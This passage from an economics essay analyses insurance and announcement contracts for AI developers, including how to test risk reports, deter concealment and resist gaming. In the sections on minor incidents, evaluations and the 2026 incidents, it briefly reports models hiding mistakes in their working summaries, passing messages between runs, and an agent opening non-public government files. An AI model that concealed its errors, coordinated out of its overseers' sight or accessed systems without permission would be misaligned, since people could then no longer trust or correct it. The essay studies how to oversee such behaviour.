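Their example is an airline. Leisure travellers value a ticket at $600 for certain. Business travellers value it at $1,000 if their trip goes ahead and at nothing if it doesn't, with equal probability. The airline offers a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Business travellers choose the refundable ticket, which reveals that they are unsure, and later reveal whether they need to travel by keeping the ticket or returning it. Courty and Li say that the airline earns a third more than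 if it waited and charged everyone $600. (That is right if the two groups fill equal numbers of seats. If they are equally numerous among potential buyers, as the example states, the gain is about 22%.)

An AI developer may be in a similar position. When it signs, it may know only how likely its next model is to be risky, and it learns more after training and testing the model. Suppose a fund charges a basic premium of $5m a year and offers two plans for additional charges. Plan A has no entry fee but adds $15m if the developer later announces that the model is risky. Plan B has a $4m entry fee and adds only $5m in that case. A careful developer, with a 10% chance of a risky model, expects to pay an extra $1.5m under plan A and $4.5m under plan B, so it chooses A. A careless developer, with a 50% chance, expects to pay an extra $7.5m under A and $6.5m under B, so it chooses B. The fund therefore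 learns something about a developer's safety practices before the model exists.

The analogy with airline tickets is limited. A traveller has no reason to return a ticket they want to use, but a developer saves money by reporting that a risky model is safe. The fund must therefore still test the developer's second report against incidents.

Courty and Li (2000) conclude that the best menu depends on how informative the customer's early knowledge is, not on uncertainty that affects every customer equally. Later work made this idea more precise.

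### How far today's type predicts tomorrow's

In *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, Battaglini studied a monopoly seller whose customer has a high or low value for a good. The value follows a Markov process, so the chance of each value next period depends only on the current value. If the value never changes, the seller does best to repeat the one-period contract, as in Baron and Besanko's result. If it can change, even rarely, the best contract supplies the efficient quantity from the customer's first report of a high value onward. For a customer who keeps reporting a low value, the quantity starts below the efficient level and approaches it over time.

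The reason lies in the rent. Giving more to a low-value customer in year t makes it more tempting for a high-value customer to pose as one. The seller has to count that temptation only to the extent that today's high type is likelier than today's low type to be high in year t. Battaglini shows that this difference is

[Pr(high next | high now) − Pr(high next | low now)]^(t − 1)

The bracket equals 1 for a fixed type. For any other positively correlated type it is below 1, so the difference shrinks towards zero as t grows.

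Battaglini's contract is also less vulnerable to renegotiation than the fixed-type contracts. Under an easily satisfied condition, the two sides would not want to change it later, and the customer only has to report truthfully. *Dynamic Competitive Insurance* (Farinha Luz, 2013) applies a Markov type to insurance, with competing insurers and a buyer who privately observes its risk. The best contracts offer the buyer a choice in each period between partial cover and permanent complete cover.

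*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) gives the general treatment. Its central concept is the impulse response, which measures how much a small change in today's type changes a later type. If the type follows θ_next = φθ_now + a random shock, the impulse response t years ahead is φ^t. With φ at 0.5, a difference in today's type shrinks to half its size after one year and one-sixteenth after four.

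The link to rents is clearest for a risk-neutral developer that values x dollars of cover at θx, where θ is the probability that it will need the cover. Let x₀, x₁ and so on be its cover in successive years, I₁, I₂ and so on the impulse responses, and v the discount factor. The developer's expected gain V must then change with its first type at the rate

dV/dθ₀ = E[x₀ + v·I₁·x₁ + v²·I₂·x₂ + …]

This theorem holds for any incentive-compatible contract in their setting, under some technical conditions on the type process and the developer's payoffs. A riskier developer needs a larger gain, and each later year adds to that gain only in proportion to that year's impulse response.

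The impulse response measures how much of a difference in this year's type carries over to next year's, not how predictable next year's type is. Baron and Besanko called their two-period version "informativeness", a term Pavan and colleagues object to. If next year's type equals this year's plus a random shock, the impulse response is 1 however large the shock is. For AI, this means that unpredictable jumps between model generations don't by themselves reduce the developer's rent. The rent falls only if some of the developer's present advantage in knowledge doesn't carry over to the next model.

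### A two-year example

Suppose that neither side discounts the future and both care only about average payments. Each year, the terms leave a rent of $8m to a developer that is risky that year and nothing to a safe one. Safe and risky developers are equally common in the long run. With only two types, the impulse response is the bracket in Battaglini's formula, called persistence in this example. It is the probability that a risky developer is still risky next year, minus the probability that a safe one has become risky.

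At signing, the insurer can charge every developer the amount a safe developer expects to gain in year two. The safe developer then expects to break even, while a risky one expects to gain more than it paid.

| Persistence | Chance of being risky in year two, if risky now / safe now | Charge at signing | Year-two rent that the risky developer keeps | Its rent over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
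| 1 | 100% / 0% | $0 | $8m | $16m |
| 0.5 | 75% / 25% | $2m | $4m | $12m |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | $4m | $0 | $8m |

With persistence at 0, the developer will have private information in year two but has none of it when it signs, so it has to buy its future rent at a fair price. An insurer should therefore try to sign before the developer knows much about its next model, for instance before training starts. The developer then has to pay in advance for a benefit it may not receive, which is hard for a company short of cash. The insurer must also be able to commit to the whole contract, as Pavan and colleagues assume the principal can.

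Low persistence also makes announcements harder to test, because later incidents reveal little about an announcement that has gone out of date. If persistence is 0.5 from each year to the next, a developer that is safe at signing expects 1.1 incidents over ten years and a risky one expects 1.4, compared with 0.5 and 2.0 if their types were fixed. A single test after ten years could hardly distinguish 1.1 expected incidents from 1.4, so the developer has to make new announcements, and the principal has to test each one against the incidents in the period it covers.

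### Testing a series of announcements

The principal can do this by taking the number of incidents each year (0 or 1), subtracting the probability that the developer announced for that year, and adding up the differences. If the announcements are correct, the average difference approaches zero, even if the risk changes from year to year. The developer whose risk rose from 0.05 to 0.20 after five years could pass by raising its announcement at the same time. Its expected total over ten years would then be 1.25 incidents instead of 0.5, and the limit would rise to match.

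Pavan and colleagues prove that if a contract makes truth the developer's best policy after honest reports, it also makes truth the best policy after a lie, provided that the developer's type follows a Markov process and its payoff in each year doesn't depend on its earlier types. Under these conditions, the developer's incentives today depend only on its present type and its past reports, so a developer that has lied once doesn't need to keep lying for consistency.

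A test of the average still misses some lies. Suppose a developer alternates between a risk of 0.05 and one of 0.20 but announces 0.125 every year. Its surprises average zero, and at fair premiums it pays the same in total as an honest developer. But if a regulator restricts models with an announced risk above 0.15, the false announcements let the developer avoid the restrictions every second year. The principal could catch this by running a separate test for each kind of model the developer releases, but each test would cover fewer years and so be weaker.

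### Why the risk changed

A developer might raise its announcement from 0.05 to 0.20 for quite different reasons, and a contract should not treat them all alike.

New information changes the developer's estimate but not the risk itself. If testers discover a flaw in a model that has been on sale for a year, the model was risky all along. The fund wants the developer to report the flaw, so it should raise the premium from that date but not penalize the developer for its earlier good-faith estimate of 0.05.

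New technology changes the risk itself. A model that can run code and operate other software may cause losses that its predecessor could not. The new model therefore warrants a new announcement, and the old record should count only to the extent that the developer's practice has carried over.

The developer can also raise its own risk by taking less care, which is moral hazard. A right to announce again may make this worse, because the developer can cut its safety spending first and report the higher risk only when that benefits it. The principal usually can't tell whether the risk rose because of reduced care or because of the technology itself. It sees only the incidents and what the developer chooses to show it, and a developer that has cut its safety budget has a strong incentive to blame the technology.

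### Using the record to keep a developer careful

Suppose that care costs $4m a year and lowers the annual probability of an incident from 0.20 to 0.05. Care is worth the cost because it prevents an average of $15m in losses a year. But a fully insured developer with a fixed premium saves $4m a year by not taking care.

Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that repetition can largely solve this problem. If the relationship lasts long enough, each side can get nearly the average payoff of any arrangement that both prefer to what they would get from dealing with each other once. This is an approximate equilibrium, in which either side might still gain by cheating, but only slightly. One careless year is almost impossible to detect, but many raise the average loss, which the principal can punish. Radner (1985), in *Repeated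 Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, extended the argument to parties that discount the future, as long as their discount factors are close enough to 1.

In Rubinstein and Yaari's infinite contract, an owner gains nothing by taking less care while its record is good. A test with an end date is much weaker. Suppose the developer has been careful for nine years, and the ten-year test allows one incident, with a $322m penalty for failing. The developer has a 63% chance of having had no incident, in which case it will pass whatever happens in year ten. It has a 7% chance of having had at least two, in which case it will fail regardless. Care in year ten can affect the result only in the remaining 30% of cases, so in the other 70% the developer would save $4m by taking none.

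Making the developer bear a fixed share of every loss avoids that gap. Care costs $4m and reduces the chance of an incident by 15 percentage points, so a risk-neutral developer will take care if it bears at least $26.7m of each incident. The fund can cover the rest. In the one-year contract, by contrast, the developer had to bear the full $100m to report its type honestly. The fund could therefore use a modest share of each loss to encourage care and the long-run test to check the announcement.

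Evidence from car insurance suggests that the cost of an accident affects drivers' behaviour. Israeli employers often provide car insurance as a benefit, so many drivers don't choose their own cover. Weisburd (2012) used data from one insurer for 2001 to 2008 and found that a $100 reduction in what an accident cost the driver raised the probability of an accident by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points. But Robinson and Zheng (2010) point out in *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*, a study of drivers in Ontario and Alberta, that charging drivers for accidents encourages them to conceal accidents as well as to take care.

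Care today can also change the type that the developer will have tomorrow. Bourlès, in *Prevention incentives in long-term insurance contracts*, models a buyer whose effort in the first period makes it more likely to be a low risk in the second. If the insurer can see the effort, it charges both types the same later premium, which protects the buyer against becoming a high risk. If it can't, the premiums must differ enough to satisfy

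U(R − Π_low) − U(R − Π_high) ≥ φ/Δp

where R is income, Π is the later premium for each type, φ is the cost of effort (here not the persistence parameter), and Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of being a low risk.

For a risk-neutral developer, the gap between the premiums for a risky and a safe model must be at least the cost of the safety programme divided by Δp, the increase in the chance that the next model is safe. A $3m programme that raises this chance from 50% to 80% needs a gap of $10m. The fair gap of $15m is more than enough. If the contract promised the same premium for every future model, the developer would have no reason to run the programme. Bourlès assumes that everyone learns the later risk type, but an AI developer would have to report it. The incentive for care then depends on the test as well as the premium, because a developer that can falsely report "safe"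 gets the low premium without running the programme.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models an agent whose private information changes over time and whose actions are hidden. That agent is an AI system rather than the company that builds it, so the result applies to developers only by analogy. In one version of the model, the distortion caused by private information shrinks geometrically over time, as it does in Pavan and colleagues' work, but the distortion caused by hidden actions need not shrink. Signing a contract early might therefore reduce what an insurer pays for a developer's private information without making the developer more careful.

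### Rules for announcing again

The most obvious abuse is for a risky developer to announce 0.05 and switch to 0.20 as soon as it has its first incident. If the new announcement cancels the test of the old one, the developer pays the low premium for about four and a half of the ten years on average. It saves about $67m before discounting and never faces a penalty.

The old announcement must therefore stay binding for the years it covered, as it would after a scheduled revision. The fund must also allow fewer incidents when that period is short. If it still allowed one, a developer that switched announcements after its first incident would always pass.

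Different rules for increases and decreases would also help. The following is a proposal that draws on the theory, and no contract with an AI developer is known to use it:

- A developer can raise its announcement at any time. If it does so before an incident, it pays the higher premium from then on and faces a milder test for the earlier period.
- If it raises the announcement after an incident, the ordinary test for the earlier period still applies.
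- It can lower the announcement only for a new model, or after a change in safeguards that an outsider has checked.
- Each incident counts against the announcement that was in force when the model caused the harm, even if the harm comes to light later.

The milder test rewards a developer for reporting bad news early, but a risky developer could abuse it by announcing 0.05, saving $15m a year, and confessing shortly before it expected to be caught. The fund could limit this by collecting part of the premium the developer avoided in past years. But if it collects too much, a developer that has honestly discovered a flaw will be better off keeping quiet and hoping for no incidents.

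### An honest estimate can still be wrong

A developer may sincerely believe that its risk is 0.05 when it is 0.20. It then fails the ten-year test 62% of the time, as often as a developer that lied about the same risk, because incidents depend on the actual risk and not on what the developer believed.

Perhaps nobody, including the developer, knows the risk of a new kind of AI model. The insurance models described so far mostly assume that buyers know their own risk. Dionne and colleagues list several exceptions in which neither the buyer nor the insurer knows it, including Palfrey and Spatt's *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Learning* (1985). Palfrey and Spatt found that a series of competitive short-term contracts can lead buyers to spend too much on precautions, the opposite of ordinary moral hazard.

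The penalty is also a weaker deterrent when the developer is unsure of its own risk. At a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of $322m is just enough to deter a developer that is certain it is risky. Suppose instead that a developer thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky, and can announce only 0.05 or 0.20. Announcing 0.05 saves it $120m in premiums and carries a 36% chance of failing, which makes the expected penalty worth about $68m at signing. The savings exceed the expected penalty, so it announces 0.05. Any developer that thinks it has even a small chance of being safe would do the same.

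To change the developer's mind, the fund would have to raise the penalty to about $566m, which would raise the expected cost of false alarms to an honest safe developer from about $17m to $29m. The fund could also let the developer announce 0.125 at a premium of $12.5m, but the fund would still have to decide how many incidents to allow a developer that has admitted it doesn't know its risk.

### Reasons not to look

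With the $322m penalty, learning its type is worth nothing to the uncertain developer. If it learns that it is safe, it announces 0.05, as it would have done anyway. If it learns that it is risky, telling the truth makes it no better off than announcing 0.05, because the expected penalty cancels the premium savings. It therefore won't pay anything for an evaluation that could reveal its type. With the $566m penalty, learning its type is worth about $46m, because a developer that knows it is risky can avoid announcing 0.05 and facing an expected penalty larger than the premium savings.

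Exempting honest mistakes would make the problem worse by rewarding developers that don't investigate their risk. Suppose the fund collected the penalty only when it could prove from internal documents that the developer had known its risk was 0.20. A developer that never investigated would have no such documents, so it could announce 0.05, save $120m and owe no penalty. The penalty should therefore depend on the incidents, whatever the developer believed, even though this seems harsh on developers that tried hard and were unlucky.

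Learning more about its risk can also hurt a developer outside the contract. A report that finds a model dangerous may oblige the developer to delay a release, and the victims of a later incident could use the report in court. If these losses exceed what the contract pays for better information, the developer will prefer not to commission the report. The fund can change the payment but not the losses, which depend on how regulators and courts treat developers that look for problems and find them.

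### Paying for the search

Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, studied how to make an expert keep investigating. In each period the expert decides whether to put effort into more research, which may turn up a single important finding. The principal sees neither the effort nor the finding, but can offer a reward of fixed value and decide whether to give it based on the expert's reports and the outcome.

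The authors wanted to know when one scored report at the end gives as strong an incentive as reports along the way. They identified three cases in which it does:

- A search that finds nothing leaves the expert's estimate unchanged.
- A finding, when it comes, settles the outcome completely.
- Only one kind of finding is possible, such as a warning sign.

Looking for a dangerous ability in a model may resemble the last case. Suppose testers start out believing there is a 50% chance that the ability exists, and each month of work has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. After six months without a finding, the probability that it exists falls to about 21%. The theorem suggests that an insurer could leave the testers alone and score a single announcement at the end, if the theorem's other assumptions hold.

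If tests can produce both alarming and reassuring results, neither conclusive, it may be better to collect reports along the way. The expert's estimate drifts while nothing is found, so a reward that was large enough at first to make research worthwhile may later tempt the expert to stop working and announce whatever already looks likely. Li and Libgober show that the reward should not grow over time, because an expert could then gain by doing nothing and inventing a finding later. In some cases, to encourage early work, the principal should also guarantee a small reward even for a wrong prediction.

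Their expert, however, cares only about the reward and the cost of research. An AI developer also has a large stake in what the research finds, because a warning sign raises its premium and may delay its product. The reward would have to cover those losses too, or the developer would stop researching at the first reassuring result.

A contract could instead require particular tests and pay for them directly, so the developer would no longer save money by avoiding them. An outside evaluator could confirm that the developer ran the tests. But the developer would still know better than the evaluator where its models are likely to fail, and could steer the required tests towards what the models do well.

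## Choosing outcomes frequent enough to test the announcement

The tests so far count $100m incidents, which even a safe developer has once every twenty years on average. The harms that worry regulators most are larger and much rarer. A principal that checked an announced probability of catastrophe against actual catastrophes would wait centuries to learn whether the announcement was accurate.

### How long a test takes

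Suppose the principal runs a single test after N periods, with at most one incident in each. An honest developer has an incident with probability p₀ per period, and a liar with a higher probability p₁. The principal wants at most a 5% chance of failing an honest developer and the same limit on passing a liar.

The honest developer's count has a mean of Np₀ and a standard deviation of √(Np₀(1 − p₀)). If the count follows a normal curve, it ends up more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the limit has to be at least that far above the honest mean. By the same reasoning, it has to be at least 1.645 of the liar's standard deviations below the liar's mean. The shortest test is the one in which these two points coincide:

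N = (1.645 × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀))²

The last column of the table, calculated without the normal curve, gives the shortest test in which some whole-number limit keeps both error rates at 5% or less.

| What the principal counts | Probability if safe / risky | Normal formula | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m incidents, by year | 0.05 / 0.20 | 46 years | 50 years |
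| Catastrophes, by year | 0.001 / 0.004 | 2,700 developer-years | about 2,960 developer-years |
| Minor incidents, by month | 0.5 / 0.8 | 25 months | 28 months |

The normal curve fits poorly when an honest developer expects only a few incidents. Over 46 years a safe developer expects 2.3 incidents, and the curve gives a 6% chance of fewer than zero. A test that ran for 46 years and allowed four incidents would fail honest developers 7.9% of the time instead of 5%.

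The approximation gets worse as the honest probability gets smaller. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that early nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The formula gives about 1,470 reactor-years as the amount of data needed to distinguish the two estimates, while the exact calculation gives about 1,900, which a hundred reactors would accumulate in nineteen years.

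There are far fewer than a hundred frontier AI developers. Even if there were a hundred, their combined record would test whether announcements were accurate on average, but wouldn't show which developer had lied. A single developer that announces an annual catastrophe probability of 0.001 when the true figure is 0.004 has a 96% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. A principal that initially considered the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still put a 49.2% chance on the higher one.

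Larger penalties don't make the test workable. Suppose a catastrophe costs $100bn, so the fair premium is $100m a year for the safe developer and $400m for the risky one. Suppose also that there is a single test after ten years, which a developer fails if any catastrophe has occurred. At a discount factor of 0.95, it would take a penalty of about $102bn to deter the risky developer from claiming to be safe.

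A quadratic score does even worse. If the developer pays $100bn × (x − q)² each year, announcing 0.001 instead of 0.004 costs it an extra $100bn × 0.003², or $0.9m, in expectation but saves it $300m in premiums. When the score is scaled to the cost of the event, the expected penalty for a lie equals the premium saved times the gap between the two probabilities. That gap was 0.15 for the $100m incidents and is 0.003 here.

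### What to count instead

The principal therefore has to test the announcement against something more common. The definitions in the table are proposals.

| Outcome | Possible definition | Who observes it | Supposed link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incident | A model enters a system or opens a file without permission, whatever the loss | The developer's monitors, sometimes the victim | The same failure of control, with smaller consequences |
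| Near miss | A model attempts something that would have cost over $10m had a safeguard not stopped it | Usually the developer alone | A catastrophe may be a near miss in which the last safeguard fails |
| Independent evaluation | The share of 1,000 unseen test runs in which a model takes a forbidden action | An outside evaluator | The model may behave in use as it does in tests |
| Forecast | The developer's probability that a named event will happen by a fixed date | A referee named in the contract | The event is a step on a path to catastrophe |
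| Pooled record | Incidents at several developers, reported in one format | A central body | It could show how often small failures precede large ones |

The last column is the weak part of every row. Suppose 80% of developers with a catastrophe risk of 0.001 have minor incidents at the low monthly rate of 0.5, and the other 20% have them at the high rate of 0.8. For developers with a catastrophe risk of 0.004, the shares are reversed. If the principal runs the 25-month test and fails any developer with more than 16 incident months, it now fails about 23% of the developers that truthfully announce 0.001 and passes about 23% of those that announce 0.001 when their risk is 0.004. A longer test would push both errors down towards 20% but no lower, because even if the principal knew each developer's rate of minor incidents exactly, the link between that rate and catastrophe risk would still be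 wrong for 20% of developers.

### Minor incidents and near misses

Minor incidents can be frequent enough to test an announcement quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on models that wrote instructions into their own working summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. If the summaries were independent, about 300 would be enough to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

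An insurer should be careful with such figures because OpenAI counted the cases with its own monitor, and a weaker monitor would have found fewer. Most published incidents don't come with a denominator. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the six incident reports it released that month should not be "considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

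The developer should announce a rate per million tasks, or per some other unit that an outsider can check, because AI use grows so fast. Trout and colleagues cite an analysis of public data from 2023 to 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. An index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. A contract that ignored usage would penalize developers for growing. If an honest developer has a minor incident in half of all months and its usage then doubles, the share of months with an incident rises to 75%, and the developer fails the 25-month test 85% of the time.

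The same group's evidence on severity counts against the link between small failures and severe ones. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, but the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 the prominent case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 there were wrongful-death suits. An insurer that looked only at the frequency of small failures would have concluded that the risk was falling.

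Near misses are more closely related to catastrophes. Suppose a safe developer averages one near miss a year and a risky developer averages four, and one near miss in a thousand becomes a catastrophe because the last safeguard fails. The annual catastrophe probabilities are still 0.001 and 0.004, but the principal can now distinguish the two developers by allowing at most six near misses over three years.

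One problem is that a developer with good monitoring will record more near misses than a careless one that never notices them. The assumption that one in a thousand near misses becomes a catastrophe is also invented, and a real figure would be very hard to get because measuring it from experience would require several catastrophes. For a developer with excellent final safeguards, it might be one in ten thousand.

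### Charging for correlated harms

Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages on correlated harms depends on the same ratio. With the figures above, a charge of $100m for each near miss costs the safe developer $100m a year on average and the risky one $400m, exactly the expected cost of the catastrophes they might cause. No announcement is needed. (Weil's damages attach to actual harms, so a charge for near misses extends his idea.)

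Trout warns that good correlates may be hard to find and argues that the damages would send developers an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix. A contract could partly address his complaint about erratic courts by fixing the charge at signing, but it wouldn't make good correlates easier to find. If the true ratio is one in ten thousand, the charge is ten times too high, and the developer has a $100m incentive to conceal each near miss.

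The announcement contract depends less on the ratio than Weil's damages do. The principal could ask the developer to announce its rate of near misses and then test that number directly. Nobody can verify what the rate implies for catastrophes, but the principal could at least argue about that separately.

### Evaluations and forecasts

An evaluator can repeat a test thousands of times, so 2,700 runs, which might take days, can replace the 2,700 developer-years. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers set prices using evaluation scores in place of the loss data they lack. There is some evidence that tests can distinguish between developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar capability and age, the results differed greatly between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed.

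The evaluator has to define the forbidden action precisely in the contract, choose tests the developer hasn't seen, and run them on the model that customers will use. Even then, the score measures behaviour in tests, which can differ from behaviour in use. According to thezvi in *openai shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI said that limited use of one internal model revealed "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

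Repeated runs also provide less information when they are positively correlated. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, then n runs are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, a thousand runs and a million runs are each equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found models in training passing messages between separate runs through an internal software store and using what they read to improve their answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this can undermine the assumption that runs are independent.

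Forecasts are the most flexible substitute. The developer might state the probability that an outside evaluator will find a certain hacking ability in its next model by June, or that a customer will report an unauthorised payment within the quarter. The principal can apply the quadratic score to each answer. If the developer answers 100 such questions a year, each scored on a scale of $1m, and understates every probability by 0.1, it loses $1m a year on average. That is slightly more than it would lose from lying about catastrophe risk under a $100bn score.

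A forecast of catastrophe is a product of several probabilities, and the last one usually goes untested. Suppose a disaster requires a dangerous ability (probability 0.2), then a theft of the model by someone who wants to use it (0.1), then a failure of society's defences. If the last probability is 0.05, the probability of disaster is 0.001, and if it is 0.20, the probability of disaster is 0.004. A developer can report the first two honestly, earn a perfect score, and still misstate the overall risk by lying about the third. The developer can also influence some of the events it forecasts, so the contract should leave out any that it could easily bring about.

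### Pooled records and correlated failures

The Closed Claims Project is a good example of pooling in medicine. Malpractice insurers shared confidential claims with the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that doctors who adopted the practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Many people credit the project with a large part of the improvement, though medicine also changed in other ways.

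The same group proposes a database of AI incidents that would record, among other things, the underlying model, whether it was in testing or in use, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and any logs. An announcement contract would also need a record of how much the model was used and the date the developer first knew of the incident.

Pooling data across developers helps most with intermediate outcomes such as near misses. Ten developers with annual catastrophe risks between 0.001 and 0.004 would produce an expected 0.1 to 0.4 catastrophes over ten years, so the pooled data would still provide almost no information about the worst events. The same developers would produce between 100 and 400 near misses, enough to establish a normal rate. The principal could then compare each developer with the others over the same months, and would not mistake a new kind of attack that hit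 everyone at once for evidence that one developer had lied.

Such common shocks are likely. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect can cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. If the contract counts each loss, such a defect can make an honest developer fail its test in an afternoon. Counting each root cause once is a better way to test a frequency, because the defect then counts as a single incident. This count leaves out severity, though, so the fund should set its reserves and the developer's share of losses by the total damage. It also gives the developer a reason to argue that fifty failures had one cause, so an outside investigator with access to the logs should decide whether they did.

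### When the developer keeps the record

In Dionne and Lasserre's infinite-horizon contract, an honest buyer has no reason to hide a loss, because the buyer would lose the compensation and get no lasting benefit.

An end date changes this. Suppose a safe developer that announced its risk truthfully is in year nine of the ten-year test, which allows one incident, and has just had its second. If it reports the incident, it receives $100m from the fund and owes a $322m penalty a year later. If it quietly pays the victims itself, it owes no penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying silent leaves it about $206m better off.

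Dionne and colleagues show that an insurer offering a two-year contract with full commitment can set the terms so that no type gains from hiding an accident, although it makes less profit than if it could see accidents directly.

Minor incidents and near misses are harder to protect from concealment. A near miss has no victim and leads to no claim, so a developer loses nothing by hiding it. The outcomes frequent enough to test an announcement are therefore also the easiest to hide. Some are never recorded because, as Trout and colleagues point out, AI agents often fail silently, continuing to run normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

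The principal has to replace the missing claim with a fine. If reporting a near miss raises the developer's expected penalty by $2m, and outsiders would discover one concealed near miss in four, the fine for concealment must be at least $8m. If they would discover only one in a hundred, the fine must be at least $200m. Better detection is usually cheaper than a fine of that size. Cloud companies, customers and the owners of affected systems hold records that the developer can't alter, and an auditor could compare a random sample of those records with the developer's list.

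Amnesty for prompt reports reduces what a developer loses by reporting a near miss, but the near miss should still count towards the test. Otherwise, a risky developer could promptly report all its near misses and pass. The amnesty should cover fines, and perhaps lawsuits and new restrictions. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on NASA's for aviation. Its reports would be useful for pooled research, but nobody could use them to test a particular developer's announcement.

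### What the 2026 incidents would have looked like

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site on 18 June 2026, during an internal test. OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the government on 10 September, which was 84 days after the access according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Under the definitions above, this would be a minor incident of the kind a principal would want to count.

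The system's owner learned of the incident from OpenAI's email, so outside detection played no part in uncovering it. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a contract that relied on the developer's ordinary monitoring would have missed it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the email came about four weeks later. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may well be true, but careful checking is hard to distinguish from stalling, so a contract should require a short notice within days of discovery and allow the details to follow.

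Delays also weaken the test. Suppose incidents take three months to come to light and the principal settles the 25-month test on the last day. The principal then sees only the incidents from the first 22 months, and the share of liars who pass rises from about 5% to 27%. The principal can easily fix this by waiting several more months to settle and holding the bond until then.

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed date, and Tom's Hardware notes that these include cases affecting third parties, which get an initial notice "as soon as possible". A contract should instead set the firmest deadline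 for cases that affect third parties. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. This is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but a contract could not leave that decision to a developer whose penalty depended on the number of cases.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. None of these companies faced a penalty for a bad record, and companies that did would probably disclose fewer incidents.

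### Improving the record without reducing the risk

When money depends on the number of near misses recorded, a developer has a reason to lower that number even if its risk of catastrophe doesn't change. Suppose a risky developer averages four near misses a year and spends $20m a year on a filter that stops only the kind the contract counts. Its recorded average falls to one, but its risk of catastrophe stays at 0.004. It announces a risk of 0.001, saves $300m a year, and passes the three-year test about 97% of the time without hiding any reports.

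Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a result about a stranger version of this problem. The insurer charges the operator of an AI agent a toll for each risky action. If the agent's command is so badly formed that the software rejects it, there is no action and no toll, so an unreliable agent looks safe. The operator gains from more failures whenever

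average toll > value of a successful action + cost of a failed one

If these are $3, $1 and $0.50, each failure leaves the operator $1.50 better off. A fee for every failed command removes this gain if it is at least as large as the average toll. In Chen's trials, one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid output about 36% of the time, although nobody has shown that operators choose such models to save on tolls. Chen's operator deploys agents and may not build them, but a developer's contract also needs to record failed and blocked actions separately and never count them as safe.

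Chen also covers operators that split their activity between related companies. In an announcement contract, a developer with two subsidiaries could claim two allowances of one incident each, so the principal should combine the records of all companies under common control. A developer might also describe one model in the contract and deploy another. Chen addresses this with penalties that make naming the real model at least as profitable as naming a different one.

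Filters aimed at the contract's definition are harder to rule out, because a filter that stops near misses is often useful. The principal could list twenty kinds of outcome at signing and pick five at random when it settles the contract, so that a developer would have to improve on all twenty to be confident of passing. It could also keep some evaluations secret and check whether results on them improve along with results on the public ones. If near misses fall by three-quarters but results on the secret evaluations don't improve, the principal has reason to doubt that the risk has fallen.

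A smaller discount for a low announcement can also make gaming less worthwhile. A developer that saves $300m a year by announcing 0.001 can afford an elaborate filter. If the discount were $15m, the $20m filter would cost more than it saved, but a truly safe developer would then pay $285m a year more than its risk warranted.

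## How similar contracts have worked in banks and utilities

Banks and energy networks have worked under contracts of this kind since the 1990s. A bank reports how much it could lose by trading, or a network company reports what it expects to spend. The report sets terms that later results can change. These schemes are simpler than Dionne and Lasserre's contract, but they show how real firms behave when they can gain money by reporting a low or high number.

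### The Basel back-test

Value at risk (VaR) is a bank's estimate of the trading loss it should exceed on only a small share of days. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $50m at the 99% level should lose more than $50m on about one trading day in a hundred. In January 1996 the Basel Committee, which agrees international standards for bank regulation, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. It is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting a low VaR.

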